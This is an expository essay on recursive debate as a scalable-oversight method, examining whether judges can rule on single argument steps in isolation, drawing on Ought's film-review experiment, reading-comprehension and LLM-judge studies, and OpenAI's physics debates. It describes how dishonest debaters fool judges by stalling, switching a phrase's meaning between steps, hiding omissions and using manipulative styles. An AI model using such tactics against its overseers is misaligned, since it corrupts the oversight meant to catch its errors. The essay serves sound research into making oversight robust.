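# Whether Single Argument Steps Can Be Judged Correctly in Isolation

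## Recursive debate and what its judge is asked to decide

Recursive debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue over a claim. They split it into smaller claims, choose one to argue about next, and repeat this until the remaining claim is small enough for a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, to rule on. That ruling decides the whole debate, and developers would use it as the reward in training. The theory behind the method assumes that the judge can rule correctly on the small claim without reading the debate that led to it.

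### Why anyone wants a weak judge

Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback. A person scores or compares a system's outputs, and training makes outputs like the preferred ones more frequent. This works as long as the person can tell good work from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the OpenAI paper that introduced the debate method, grades tasks by how much the human can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip for a robot with an unfamiliar body, but anyone can recognise a good one. In harder tasks, the person can neither do the work nor judge the result, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading code whether it will run. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general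 problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it.

Human judges are short of time as well as skill. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of drafting laws and contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. Experts could read every line, but reading a whole contract to produce one training label takes far too much of their time. Reading more carefully might not help much either. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

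### From a whole dispute to one step

In debate, a second AI system looks for flaws in what the first one says. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information, so the game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues hypothesize that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

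"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing a holiday destination. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge is inclined towards Bali. The Alaska debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. All the possible points and replies would form an enormous tree, and the debate follows one path down it. If both debaters choose their moves well, the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, one game of Go between strong players is evidence about the opening moves, and a novice can score the finished game.

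The 2018 paper also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. A judge network that saw six randomly chosen pixels identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. The judge saw all six pixels together, so the result supports letting opponents select the evidence but doesn't show whether a judge can rule on one piece alone.

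Recursive debate narrows a dispute step by step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a pull request, a package of changes that a programmer submits to a shared body of code. One debater wrote the changes and the other criticizes them. The critic claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The author defends the function by tracing through it. The critic picks out one line of the trace, a call to a software library, and claims that the library does not behave that way. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the version in production differs from the documented one. A person can check the version quickly without understanding the pull request. But the answer settles who was right about the code only if each narrower question decides the one before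 it. A version mismatch that doesn't affect the function's output, for example, wouldn't show that the function is wrong.

### Two questions at a node

A smaller example shows the structure. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, an account of debate experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, have a dishonest debater claim that there are nine primes up to 20. (There are eight.) The debate moves to the claim that five of them are no greater than 10, and then to the claim that two lie between 5 and 10. With the unvisited branches filled in, the argument tree looks like this:

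- There are 9 primes up to 20.
  - There are 5 primes up to 10.
    - There are 3 primes up to 5.
    - There are 2 primes between 5 and 10.
  - There are 4 primes from 11 to 20.

The main claim is at the top of the tree, its subclaims are below it, and the claims that nobody splits further are the leaves. Only one leaf is false, and the honest debater steers the debate towards it. The judge checks the numbers from 6 to 10, finds that 7 is the only prime among them, and rules against the main claim without checking every number up to 20.

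A judge in this tree could be asked either of two questions. The truth question is whether a given subclaim is true. The support question is whether the subclaims, if true, establish the claim above them. Here, answering the support question means checking the addition (3 + 2 = 5 and 5 + 4 = 9) and checking that the ranges cover everything exactly once. The two answers can differ, since subclaims may be false and still support a claim, or true and fail to support it. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, therefore count an argument as flawed if some node does not follow from its children or if any answer in it is wrong.

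Schemes differ in who judges whether subclaims support the claim above them. The research organisation Ought (2020) asked people to do it. Some participants rated a main claim assuming its subclaims were true, others rated a subclaim against quotations, and none saw the other steps. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues tried, a debater could object either to a particular claim or to the overall structure of an argument. In the formal model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a human judges only the leaves. A fixed program determines whether the answers at one level support the level above, and in their standard example it only checks that both halves of a computation are correct. That is reasonable for a computation, but in a legal argument somebody also has to judge whether the subclaims support the main claim.

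The assumption under test is that a judge can answer both questions correctly after seeing only one step, without the rest of the argument or the source it draws on. Versions of debate rely on this assumption to different degrees. Ought notes that in the 2018 proposal the judge usually looks at the entire debate. Under the rules in *Writeup*, judges were supposed to concentrate on the final round but could consult earlier rounds to find out what the final round's claims meant. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe human judges as ruling only on the final sub-problem.

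Irving and colleagues had worried about this from the start. They imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics unfamiliar to the judge. The debate narrows to a single inference: the free functor from Set to Group is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor; forgetful functors are unique; left adjoints are unique; so the free functor from Set to Group is unique. Someone who has never heard of functors can see that the conclusion follows, provided each term keeps the same meaning throughout. Irving and colleagues expect this to leave readers uneasy, and ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw. They also consider a judge who can follow only three of a hundred statements at a time. In theory such a judge remains powerful, but they suspect that real people working this way would make more mistakes.

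### The judge as an oracle

In the theory, the assumption enters with the definition of the judge. The 2018 paper replaces the human with a function H: Q → {0,1}, which takes a statement and returns one bit, true or false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, use what computer scientists call an oracle, a black box that answers any question in a single step of computation:

O: {0,1}^l → {0,1}

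Human judgement is modelled as an oracle that takes a question as a string of l bits and answers yes or no. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the simplest protocol that uses this oracle. One debater writes out every step of a computation, predicting the human's answer wherever the computation calls for human judgement. The opponent points to one step as wrong. A verifier reads that step, asks the oracle at most one question, and declares the winner. The model's main attraction is that the number of human judgements stays the same however long the computation is.

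Because the oracle is a function, it gives the same answer to the same string wherever that string appears in the tree. Any context that bears on the answer therefore has to be in the string. The model allows for this, provided that someone knows which parts of the context to include, but each added bit increases the time the verifier needs.

A person may answer the same question differently each time, and the 2023 paper also covers an oracle whose answers are independent random draws. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* writes this as H: X → ΔY, a map from each question to a probability distribution over answers, which still depends only on the question. Asking the question repeatedly averages out the random variation, but the same context is missing each time.

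*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the extended Church–Turing thesis as a reason to expect that a powerful AI system's work can be broken into steps a human can judge. The thesis holds that a simple standard machine can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Since human judgement and the AI system's work are both computations, the human-judgeable version should be longer by at most a polynomial factor. The post concedes that even this could make it too long for anyone to write out. The argument also doesn't show that steps written in English would be easy to check. Each step of a simple machine is easy to check because a rule fixes the few symbols it depends on, but English sentences have no such rule, and no step of the machine checks whether its symbols mean what the original question meant.

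### The induction and what it needs

Suppose that every leaf of a tree is true and that at every node the subclaims c₁, …, c_q together imply the claim c above them. Then the claims just above the leaves are true, so the claims above those are true, and so on up to the main claim.

Debate uses the same argument in reverse. If the main claim is false, either its subclaims fail to imply it or one of them is false. If a subclaim is false, the same holds one level down. Following the false claims down the tree must therefore lead to a bad inference or a false leaf, and an honest debater who can see the way leads the judge there. A tree with two subclaims at every node and 20 levels of splitting has more than a million leaves, but the debaters make only 20 choices to reach one. Beth Barnes, who worked on the OpenAI experiments, explained the idea to Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, as one debater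 holding a tree in its head while the other searches it for a flawed leaf. If the leaf the searcher picks turns out to be sound, that is a reason to trust the whole tree, but a weak one when the searcher cannot find the flaw, as happens with obfuscated arguments.

The induction concerns what is true, whereas a judge delivers verdicts. Passing from verdicts to truth takes three conditions.

The judge's verdict on a step must not change with context. If a judge accepts a step in isolation but would rightly reject it after seeing the rest of the argument, the induction appears to hold even though it contains a bad step.

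Words must also keep the same meaning throughout the tree. In the prime example, if "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the leaf is true but 5 is counted twice in the sum. If it excludes 5, the sum works but the leaf is false. Buhl and colleagues warn that a debater might define a term differently in different subclaims, and that judges who see only leaves might not notice.

Finally, errors must be too few to matter, which is a strict condition because an opponent can exploit them. A judge who is wrong about one leaf in a hundred is wrong about some ten thousand leaves of the 20-level tree. A dishonest critic needs only one true leaf that the judge would reject, and a dishonest author can build an argument around a false leaf that the judge would accept. For this reason Buhl and colleagues worry about systematic errors, such as those caused by claims that play on biases or emotions, though they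 expect random errors to average out over training. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in oversight.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study oversight with one AI system instead of two. They formally require the computation to be robust, meaning that its output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. They argue that a non-robust output means little when the answers come from error-prone humans. The tree in the induction is not robust, since a single false leaf can overturn the main claim. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This should help with slips, but much less with mistakes that most people share.

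### Deductive and defeasible steps

How much the context can matter depends on the type of inference. A deductive step stays valid whatever premises one adds:

> Every prime above 2 is odd, and 19 is a prime above 2.
> Therefore 19 is odd.

A defeasible step is reasonable on the evidence given, but further evidence can overturn it:

> You want somewhere warm, and Bali is warmer than Alaska.
> Therefore you should go to Bali.

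No later information can invalidate the inference about 19. The inference about Bali no longer holds once we learn that the passport is delayed, but it holds again once we learn about the expedited service. In terms of probability, P(C | E) can be high while P(C | E, F) is low, where C is the conclusion, E is the evidence and F is a further fact.

Once the meanings of the words are fixed, whether the premises of a deductive step support its conclusion depends only on the lines the judge sees. Missing context can hide a shift of meaning or a false premise, but it cannot make a valid inference invalid. With a defeasible step, a judge may weigh the available evidence correctly and still reach a conclusion that the full evidence would reverse. The induction does not prevent this error, because it requires subclaims that imply the claim above them, and "reasonable on the evidence given" is a weaker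 standard.

In debate, the opponent is expected to supply the missing fact. In Irving and colleagues' version, a debate ends when a debater resigns, believing that no further statement would change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure. In the holiday debate, the judge might have felt sure of Bali before anyone mentioned the passport, and sure of Alaska before hearing of the expedited service. A fact that would change the judgment therefore reaches the judge whenever the opponent knows it and can fit it into a short statement. The passport delay fits into one sentence, but some evidence that would change a judgment is spread across a whole document.

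## Claims about film reviews judged one step at a time

The most direct human test of the assumption is still one that Ought published in January 2020. Participants judged arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews one step at a time, without reading the reviews. They did somewhat better than chance under some ways of combining their ratings. They made many of their errors because the step they were judging left out text they needed.

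### How the experiment worked

An expert read the whole of a randomly chosen review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, whether true or false, by writing subclaims and choosing quotations to support each one. A different expert, who had also read the review, attacked every step using only quotations from the review. A rebuttal quotation might show that the review does not support a subclaim, or that a supporting quotation means something else in context.

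Ought prepared each argument at three depths. At depth 0, participants saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 characters of rebuttals. At depth 2, subclaims were added between the claim and the quotations, and each participant rated either the main claim given its subclaims or one subclaim given its quotations. Nobody had to check whether the quotations were accurate, so participants at depth 2 were always answering the support question, which is how likely the few lines they saw made the claim.

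At least four people rated each step from 0 to 100%, and the step passed if a chosen percentile of their ratings was above a threshold. For example, if four people rated a step at 10, 20, 30 and 40%, the 25th percentile would be 17.5%, and the step would pass if the threshold was lower than that. A claim counted as true only if every step in its tree passed. Ought's priority was to avoid accepting false claims, and this rule errs on the side of rejection. It also gives the same result as a recursive debate in which the critic always picks the step that the judge is most inclined to reject.

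### Results and how far they moved

Ought built 51 trees and analysed the 49 that had at least four judgments on every step. Of the 49 main claims, 24 were true and 25 false. The depth-2 versions contained 207 steps, about four per tree, and participants made 2,722 judgments across the three depths.

Without an argument, participants were evidently guessing. Their median rating was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose true or false, they got 20 of 51 claims right. For each depth, Ought then searched for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, recall is the share of true claims that are accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.

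| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.08 |
| Depth 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Depth 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.42 |

(The counts at depths 0 and 1 add up to all 51 trees.)

Participants' accuracy at depth 2 was 0.69, a modest gain over the 0.51 they would have scored by rejecting every claim, and they rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Recursive debate relies on added depth to improve judgments, but splitting the argument into subclaims made almost no difference here. Participants at depth 2 accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than those at depth 1, and Ought says its results do not show whether the two depths differ significantly. Depth 2 also had a small advantage, because the people rating a main claim saw up to 400 characters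 of subclaims, while depth-1 participants saw 200 characters of quotations.

The accuracy figures also overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data. At depth 2 it chose the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. With seven or eight ratings per step, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest rating, so a step passed only if its most sceptical reader gave it at least about a one in four chance. Raising the threshold to 29% changed little (accuracy 0.67). At the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%, however, precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59. At the median with a threshold of 75%, accuracy was 0.55 and recall 0.25. Few settings gave both high precision and high accuracy, and nobody knows whether the best one would work on new trees.

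Disagreement among participants explains much of this. Their ratings of the same step varied widely, and they tended to believe the claims. Most steps had a mean rating above 50%, including some whose claims the experts thought false. Using the most sceptical participant's rating corrects for this tendency, while averaging the ratings preserves it. The theory of debate allows for an oracle whose answers vary randomly around the right value, but these participants erred in the same direction.

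Ought lists other weaknesses. Its employees, who knew the purpose of the experiment, wrote the claims and the trees, and were told to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree. Some participants rated several steps of the same tree. The researchers asked participants about this and discarded judgments they reported as contaminated, but a larger pool of people would have isolated the steps better.

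### The high-school activists

To study individual errors, Ought fixed the setting at the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, which let nine false claims through. One example is the claim that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A reader who sees only these lines will naturally think of teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties. Other remarks in the review suggest this, such as the mention that one member of the group is a college graduate, but the rebutting expert could not fit them into a short quotation.

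Ought expresses the problem as two probabilities, where S is the claim, q the quotation and t the whole text:

P(S | q) > 0.6

P(S | q, t) < 0.1

Both can be correct at once. The odds on S go from better than 3 to 2 in favour to worse than 9 to 1 against, so the rest of the review must count against S by a factor of at least 13.5. Suppose this weight comes from five independent remarks of equal strength, each counting against S by a factor of about 1.7. An expert who quotes one of them lowers the probability from 0.6 to about 0.47. Although the expert quotes honestly and the participant responds correctly, the estimate is still far from 0.1.

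This kind of error violates a rule in the philosophy of science called the requirement of total evidence, which Rudolf Carnap stated in 1950. Under this rule, anyone who applies inductive reasoning must use all the relevant evidence they have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he regarded it as part of the methodology of induction. On this view, someone who also has t is wrong to adopt 60% as their degree of belief in S, even though the statement that S is more than 60% likely given q is correct.

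Deductive steps don't need such a rule. In *Turns in the Evolution of the Problem of Induction*, the philosopher Carl Hempel (1981) explains the difference through what logicians call detachment. If the premises are true and the deduction is valid, one may assert the conclusion without mentioning the premises. An inductive argument gives only the probability of a hypothesis h relative to some evidence, so even if the evidence is true, one may not assert "probably h" without mentioning it.

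An argument tree detaches conclusions from their evidence at every level. In the experiment, the people who rated a main claim took its subclaims as true, without seeing the quotations or how doubtful other participants had found the subclaims. A conclusion that was only likely given two lines of a review therefore became an unqualified premise one level up. This is harmless when the steps are deductive. When they are defeasible, the tree omits information a later reader would need to notice that the conclusion no longer holds.

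No participant broke Carnap's rule, since each used everything on the screen. The experts had the rest of the evidence, but the division of labour kept it from the people making the estimates. Rebuttals were supposed to convey that evidence, but they failed to do so here because they were restricted to short quotations.

The right threshold can also depend on context. Hempel recounts Richard Rudner's argument that how probable a hypothesis must be before we accept it depends on how serious a mistake would be, so we should require a higher probability for the safety of a batch of medicine than for a batch of belt buckles. In a tree, how serious it is to wrongly accept a step depends on what else relies on that step. A judge who sees only the step can estimate its probability but can't know how probable it must be to be accepted.

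### The film banned in China

Absent evidence caused more trouble than misleading quotations. By Ought's count it contributed to eight of the nine false positives, usually together with steps that were too complex. One of these claims concerned a film banned in China. It said that the reviewer was glad to see the film's political statement reach the world despite the ban. In simplified form, the subclaims were:

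- The reviewer emphasizes what the film says politically about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasizes its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

Politics appears in the first three subclaims and excitement in the fourth, but no subclaim connects them. The reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked the missing connection. The rebutting expert could not point it out because no sentence in the review states that the reviewer's excitement was not about politics.

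A strict logician could have caught part of this error from the step alone, because the conclusion contains something that the subclaims do not. But the participants had to judge how likely the claim was, and a reviewer who dwells on a film's politics and is excited that the film is spreading may well be glad that its politics are spreading too. A participant could have noticed that this connection was missing from the step, but would have needed the review to know whether it supported the connection or suggested something else.

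Missing evidence is therefore harder to handle than a false statement, which the judge can check. An omission introduces no error into the remaining lines, and a person who has not read the source does not know what should be there.

### What a deeper tree could repair

Ought proposed several remedies but did not test them. The main one was to let the rebutting expert make claims, each with its own quotations and open to rebuttal. In the China example, the expert could write that the aspect of the film the reviewer was excited about is not stated in any subclaim. In the activist example, the expert could claim that the group are adults and support this with several facts that different people check separately. The scattered remarks would count together, although no single quotation contains them all.

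Later work with language models gives this remedy some support. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports experiments in which one model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic model agrees or disagrees in its own words, and a weaker model judges the solution. The critic could, for example, name an input on which a program fails. In three of five pairings of models, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often when they heard the critic than when they heard only the solver's defence. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge tended to summarize the objection instead of checking it. All these judges saw the whole problem, whereas a judge of film reviews who sees only one step would need evidence from outside that step to check an objection.

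A deeper tree should also help where one step requires too many judgments. Participants often had to weigh evidence against rebuttals and consider fine points of wording in a single rating. Smaller steps would separate these tasks but make the tree larger.

A deeper debate can also turn some claims about omissions into ordinary questions. To show that a review never calls a film political, a debater could ask of each paragraph whether it does. This needs a leaf for every paragraph, and it fails when the meaning comes from several paragraphs together.

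The 12 true claims that participants rejected show a similar limit. The evidence for six of them was ambiguous or indirect. One review, for example, spends a paragraph on the daily humiliations of a woman named Ruth: a racist at the nursing home where she works, a pickup truck blowing smoke in a traffic jam, and a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole is favorable to the film, though no single sentence reveals much about the film's quality. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases. They may, if debaters can spell out the paragraph's effect as a series of claims. But the judge would still have to read the whole paragraph to assess a subclaim such as "this paragraph is sympathetic to Ruth", and that requires a longer leaf rather than more levels above it.

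Other failures had little to do with depth. In five of the 12 cases, it was unclear whether the main claim was true. Mistakes by the people who built the trees contributed to eight of the cases, and for these Ought proposed having several people review the claims and trees.

Disagreement between judges matters more in larger trees, because a claim fails if any one step is rejected. Ought hoped that depth-5 trees would eventually settle a larger range of claims than depth-2 trees. If every claim had as many subclaims as in the experiment, a depth-5 tree would contain about 150 steps. If judges err independently, each sound step would have to pass about 99.5% of the time for even half of all sound trees to pass. In recursive debate, the judge evaluates only one step, but this doesn't help if a dishonest critic can predict which sound step the judge will reject.

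### Judges with a whole story and too little time

Other experiments limited judges' time instead of hiding the source. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges had 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story of around 5,000 words, usually science fiction. For each answer, writers who knew the story had written an argument of up to 500 characters and picked one to three short excerpts as evidence. Some judges received only the story, some received the story and the excerpts, and some received the story, the excerpts and the arguments.

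Excerpts improved the judges' accuracy, but adding arguments to them did not. Judges were right 63 to 70% of the time with the story alone, 72 to 74% with excerpts, and 68 to 72% with excerpts and arguments, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. A quarter of the judges surveyed afterwards said they mistrusted the arguments. Unlike Ought's participants, these judges could click on an excerpt to see it in its original place, so a quotation taken out of context was less likely to mislead them. Their main difficulty was finding the relevant part of the story.

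The two arguments were written independently, so neither answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes per judgment, but this didn't help either. When the researchers only mildly encouraged judges to abstain if unsure, 74.8% of answers were correct without arguments and 72.2% with arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

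Debate did better in later experiments that hid the text from the judge. It beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, according to the review of this work in Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text, and infer that some of the gain comes from debaters finding evidence rather than from judges verifying it better. This fits the requirement of total evidence, since an opponent who has read everything can supply the passage that changes the verdict. But the judges in these experiments followed an exchange between debaters, so their success is weak evidence about rulings on one isolated step. The same limit applies to Carro and colleagues' own experiment, in which human participants' accuracy on questions about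 unfamiliar science and technology rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a three-round debate.

Even when a debater has an opponent, missing evidence may never reach the judge, or the judge may give it the wrong weight. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to name the culprit in detective stories that they had not read and learned about only from two AI debaters. Each debater presented facts selected beforehand to favour its side and could add no new evidence in its rebuttal, so a clue that neither side had mentioned by then stayed out of the debate. Giving one side a manipulative style, such as heavy jargon or fallacious reasoning, moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers kept only manipulations that had already swayed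 at least one language model, so an arbitrary change of style would probably have a smaller effect.

### Language models as judges

No one seems to have repeated Ought's experiment directly with language models in place of the participants. *ART* (2026) does something similar, checking claims with a tree of supporting and attacking arguments. A model compares one supporting argument with one attacking argument, given only the claim directly above them, and picks the more persuasive. This isolates the step much as Ought did, but the argument the model picks may still be weak.

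*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is more informative for the activist example. It describes a system for checking whether an AI-written answer is faithful to a source text. The system splits the answer into claims, and a language model compares each claim first with overlapping chunks of the source and then with the whole. The whole-text check is meant to catch, among other failures, claims that are "locally entailed, globally overridden", which is the pattern in the example of the high-school activists. Reading by chunk can also make a true claim look unsupported. In the paper's example, a company's terms say in one sentence that only the free trial can be extended, in another that only verified new users are eligible, and in a third that an extension lasts seven days. No chunk contains all three sentences, so a judge who reads one chunk at a time finds no support for a claim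 that combines them.

On one of two test sets, the whole-text check raised the share of unfaithful answers detected from 65.5% to 71.8%, with almost no loss of precision. On the other, it caught more unfaithful answers but also raised more false alarms, and the overall score did not change. The system also wrongly flagged more faithful answers on that second set when the chunks had 15 sentences instead of 25. Asking a model to find the errors in a whole answer without splitting it into claims also gave worse results. Dividing the answer into small claims therefore helped, as long as the judge could compare each one with enough of the source. The default judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model well behind current ones, so the comparisons matter more than the absolute scores.

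Language models have difficulty spotting omissions even when they can see the source. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, June 2025) reported that models that could find a surprising sentence in a long text struggled to identify what had been deleted from number sequences, poems and code changes. The problem persisted a year later in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which tested eight designs of model judge on AI-written notes of medical consultations. Each judge read the full transcript along with the note. When shown a flawed note and a clean version of it, judges scored the flawed one lower 79 to 94% of the time if content had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63% of the time if content had been omitted, where chance is 50%. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, likewise found models less reliable at identifying how a message misleads when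 it did so by omitting information or displacing context.

Given the medical result, the participants in the China example might have missed the gap even with the review in front of them. A list of what should be there seems to help. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had models compare answers with a complete reference answer. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of incomplete answers as incomplete when it listed the claims in the answer and checked each one, but 87% when it listed the claims in the reference and looked for each in the answer. Listing the reference's claims gives the judge specific items to look for, but only someone who has the whole reference can make that list.

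## The iceberg debates: a subclaim with two meanings

Ought's participants often went wrong because they lacked evidence from the film review. A judge who has all the evidence can still go wrong if a phrase means one thing in one step and something else in another. Barnes and colleagues encountered this problem at OpenAI in 2019, when they had people debate physics puzzles. They addressed it with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know what has been said since.

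### Physics puzzles and a 90% target

The debaters were people standing in for AI systems. One argued honestly for the correct answer, and the other argued for a worse answer by any means that worked. The judges knew less physics than either of them. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little calculation but confuse most people. One of them asks about an ice cube with a large air bubble in it, floating in water. When the cube melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? (It stays the same.)

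The team also tried questions about texts, with judges who saw only quotations, but preferred physics because it makes judges deal with unfamiliar concepts. They wanted puzzles that attentive judges often got wrong and that the debaters understood. They dropped a puzzle about slinkies because videos showed what happens but nobody on the team could easily explain why.

The target was for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team originally planned to show transcripts to many online workers and test whether the debates improved their accuracy. They later preferred the absolute target because it is quicker to measure and a small average gain would not show that honesty has a systematic advantage.

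In free-form debates, debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. Judges did not decide reliably, even though they were clever and motivated, spent about an hour on a debate, and could talk to the debaters. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or repeated the most persuasive part of their case. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater understood the question but stalled by asking what "varying" meant, and then asked a new question.

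Beth Barnes told Filan that careful reading would not have solved this. Someone who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake cannot tell which accusation to pursue. The debaters know, so the rules should use their knowledge.

### The rules of the structured debates

Under the new rules, each round concerns a claim and an objection to it. The debaters write their arguments at the same time, so neither gains by setting the terms first. An argument consists of two to four subclaims, which must fit into 250 characters together with the statement they support. Each debater may then object to the other's argument, again within 250 characters. The debater who receives an objection either concedes it, which adds it to the argument, or challenges it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.

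The debate ends when it reaches a depth limit or when no challenged objection is left. The judge then decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection than without it, and the winner of that round wins the whole debate.

Judges were also told to assume that exactly one debater was trying to be helpful and truthful. Clear evidence of a lie therefore settled the debate, and judges could accept any claim both debaters agreed on. In training, both AI systems might lie. Barnes and colleagues argue that this does not change the best strategy, as long as judges prefer honesty to every dishonest strategy. But they worry that such judges might not reward a debater for becoming slightly less dishonest, which would make honesty hard to learn.

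At first the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue, as a worst case. But a debater who can choose without penalty can keep returning to the same question, so that the debate never reaches anything the judge understands. By December 2020 Barnes and Christiano had changed the rule so that choosing the objection cut the debater's score slightly. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is will regain those points by winning, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument loses points each round and finds no mistake.

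### How one phrase passes two checks

Recursion kept the debaters on one point, but it made the outcome depend heavily on wording. Normally the surrounding text tells a reader what a phrase refers to. Isolating a step removes that text, and 250 characters leave little room to replace it, especially if the judge is new to the concept. Dishonest debaters exploited this by claiming to have meant whatever was convenient.

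The argument has this form:

1. X is true.
2. X implies Y.
3. Therefore Y.

X can mean X₁, which is true but does not imply Y, or X₂, which implies Y but is false. Neither reading makes lines 1 and 2 both correct, so the argument fails.

The dishonest debater waits to see which line the opponent challenges. If it is line 1, the debater claims to have meant X₁ and shows that X₁ is true. If it is line 2, the debater claims to have meant X₂ and shows that X₂ implies Y. In both cases the judge sees a line that is correct under the meaning the debater gives, and rightly accepts it. To catch the switch, the judge would need to know what X meant in the other line. More evidence about the world or better logic would not help.

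The argument about primes up to 20 has this form. Y is the claim that there are five primes up to 10, and X is the subclaim that two of them lie between 5 and 10. If the range includes 5 (X₁), X is true but the sum counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5 (X₂), the addition is valid but X is false. When the honest debater disputes the count, the dishonest one lists 5 and 7. When the honest debater disputes the addition, the dishonest one says the ranges do not overlap.

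The iceberg example came up in the team's debates. An iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. One debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. A floating object always displaces its own weight of water.

Suppose the ice weighs 900 grams. The trapped air weighs almost nothing, so the iceberg must displace 900 cm³ of water with or without it. At first, 800 cm³ of ice and 100 cm³ of air lie below the waterline. Once the air has escaped and water has filled the hole, 900 cm³ of ice lies below the waterline.

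| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Displacement before | Displacement after | "Its displacement increases" | "So the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice only (X₁) | 800 cm³ | 900 cm³ | True | Does not follow |
| Ice and trapped air (X₂) | 900 cm³ | 900 cm³ | False | Would follow |

The ice does sink lower, but it only fills the space the air had occupied, and the water level stays the same.

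An honest debater can try to explain this to the judge: "Earlier you needed the total displacement to increase, but here you defend only the displacement of the ice." To follow this explanation, the judge has to compare two steps, which recursion was supposed to make unnecessary. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations did not work reliably. They expected more difficulty with less familiar concepts, since volume and displacement are fairly easy ones.

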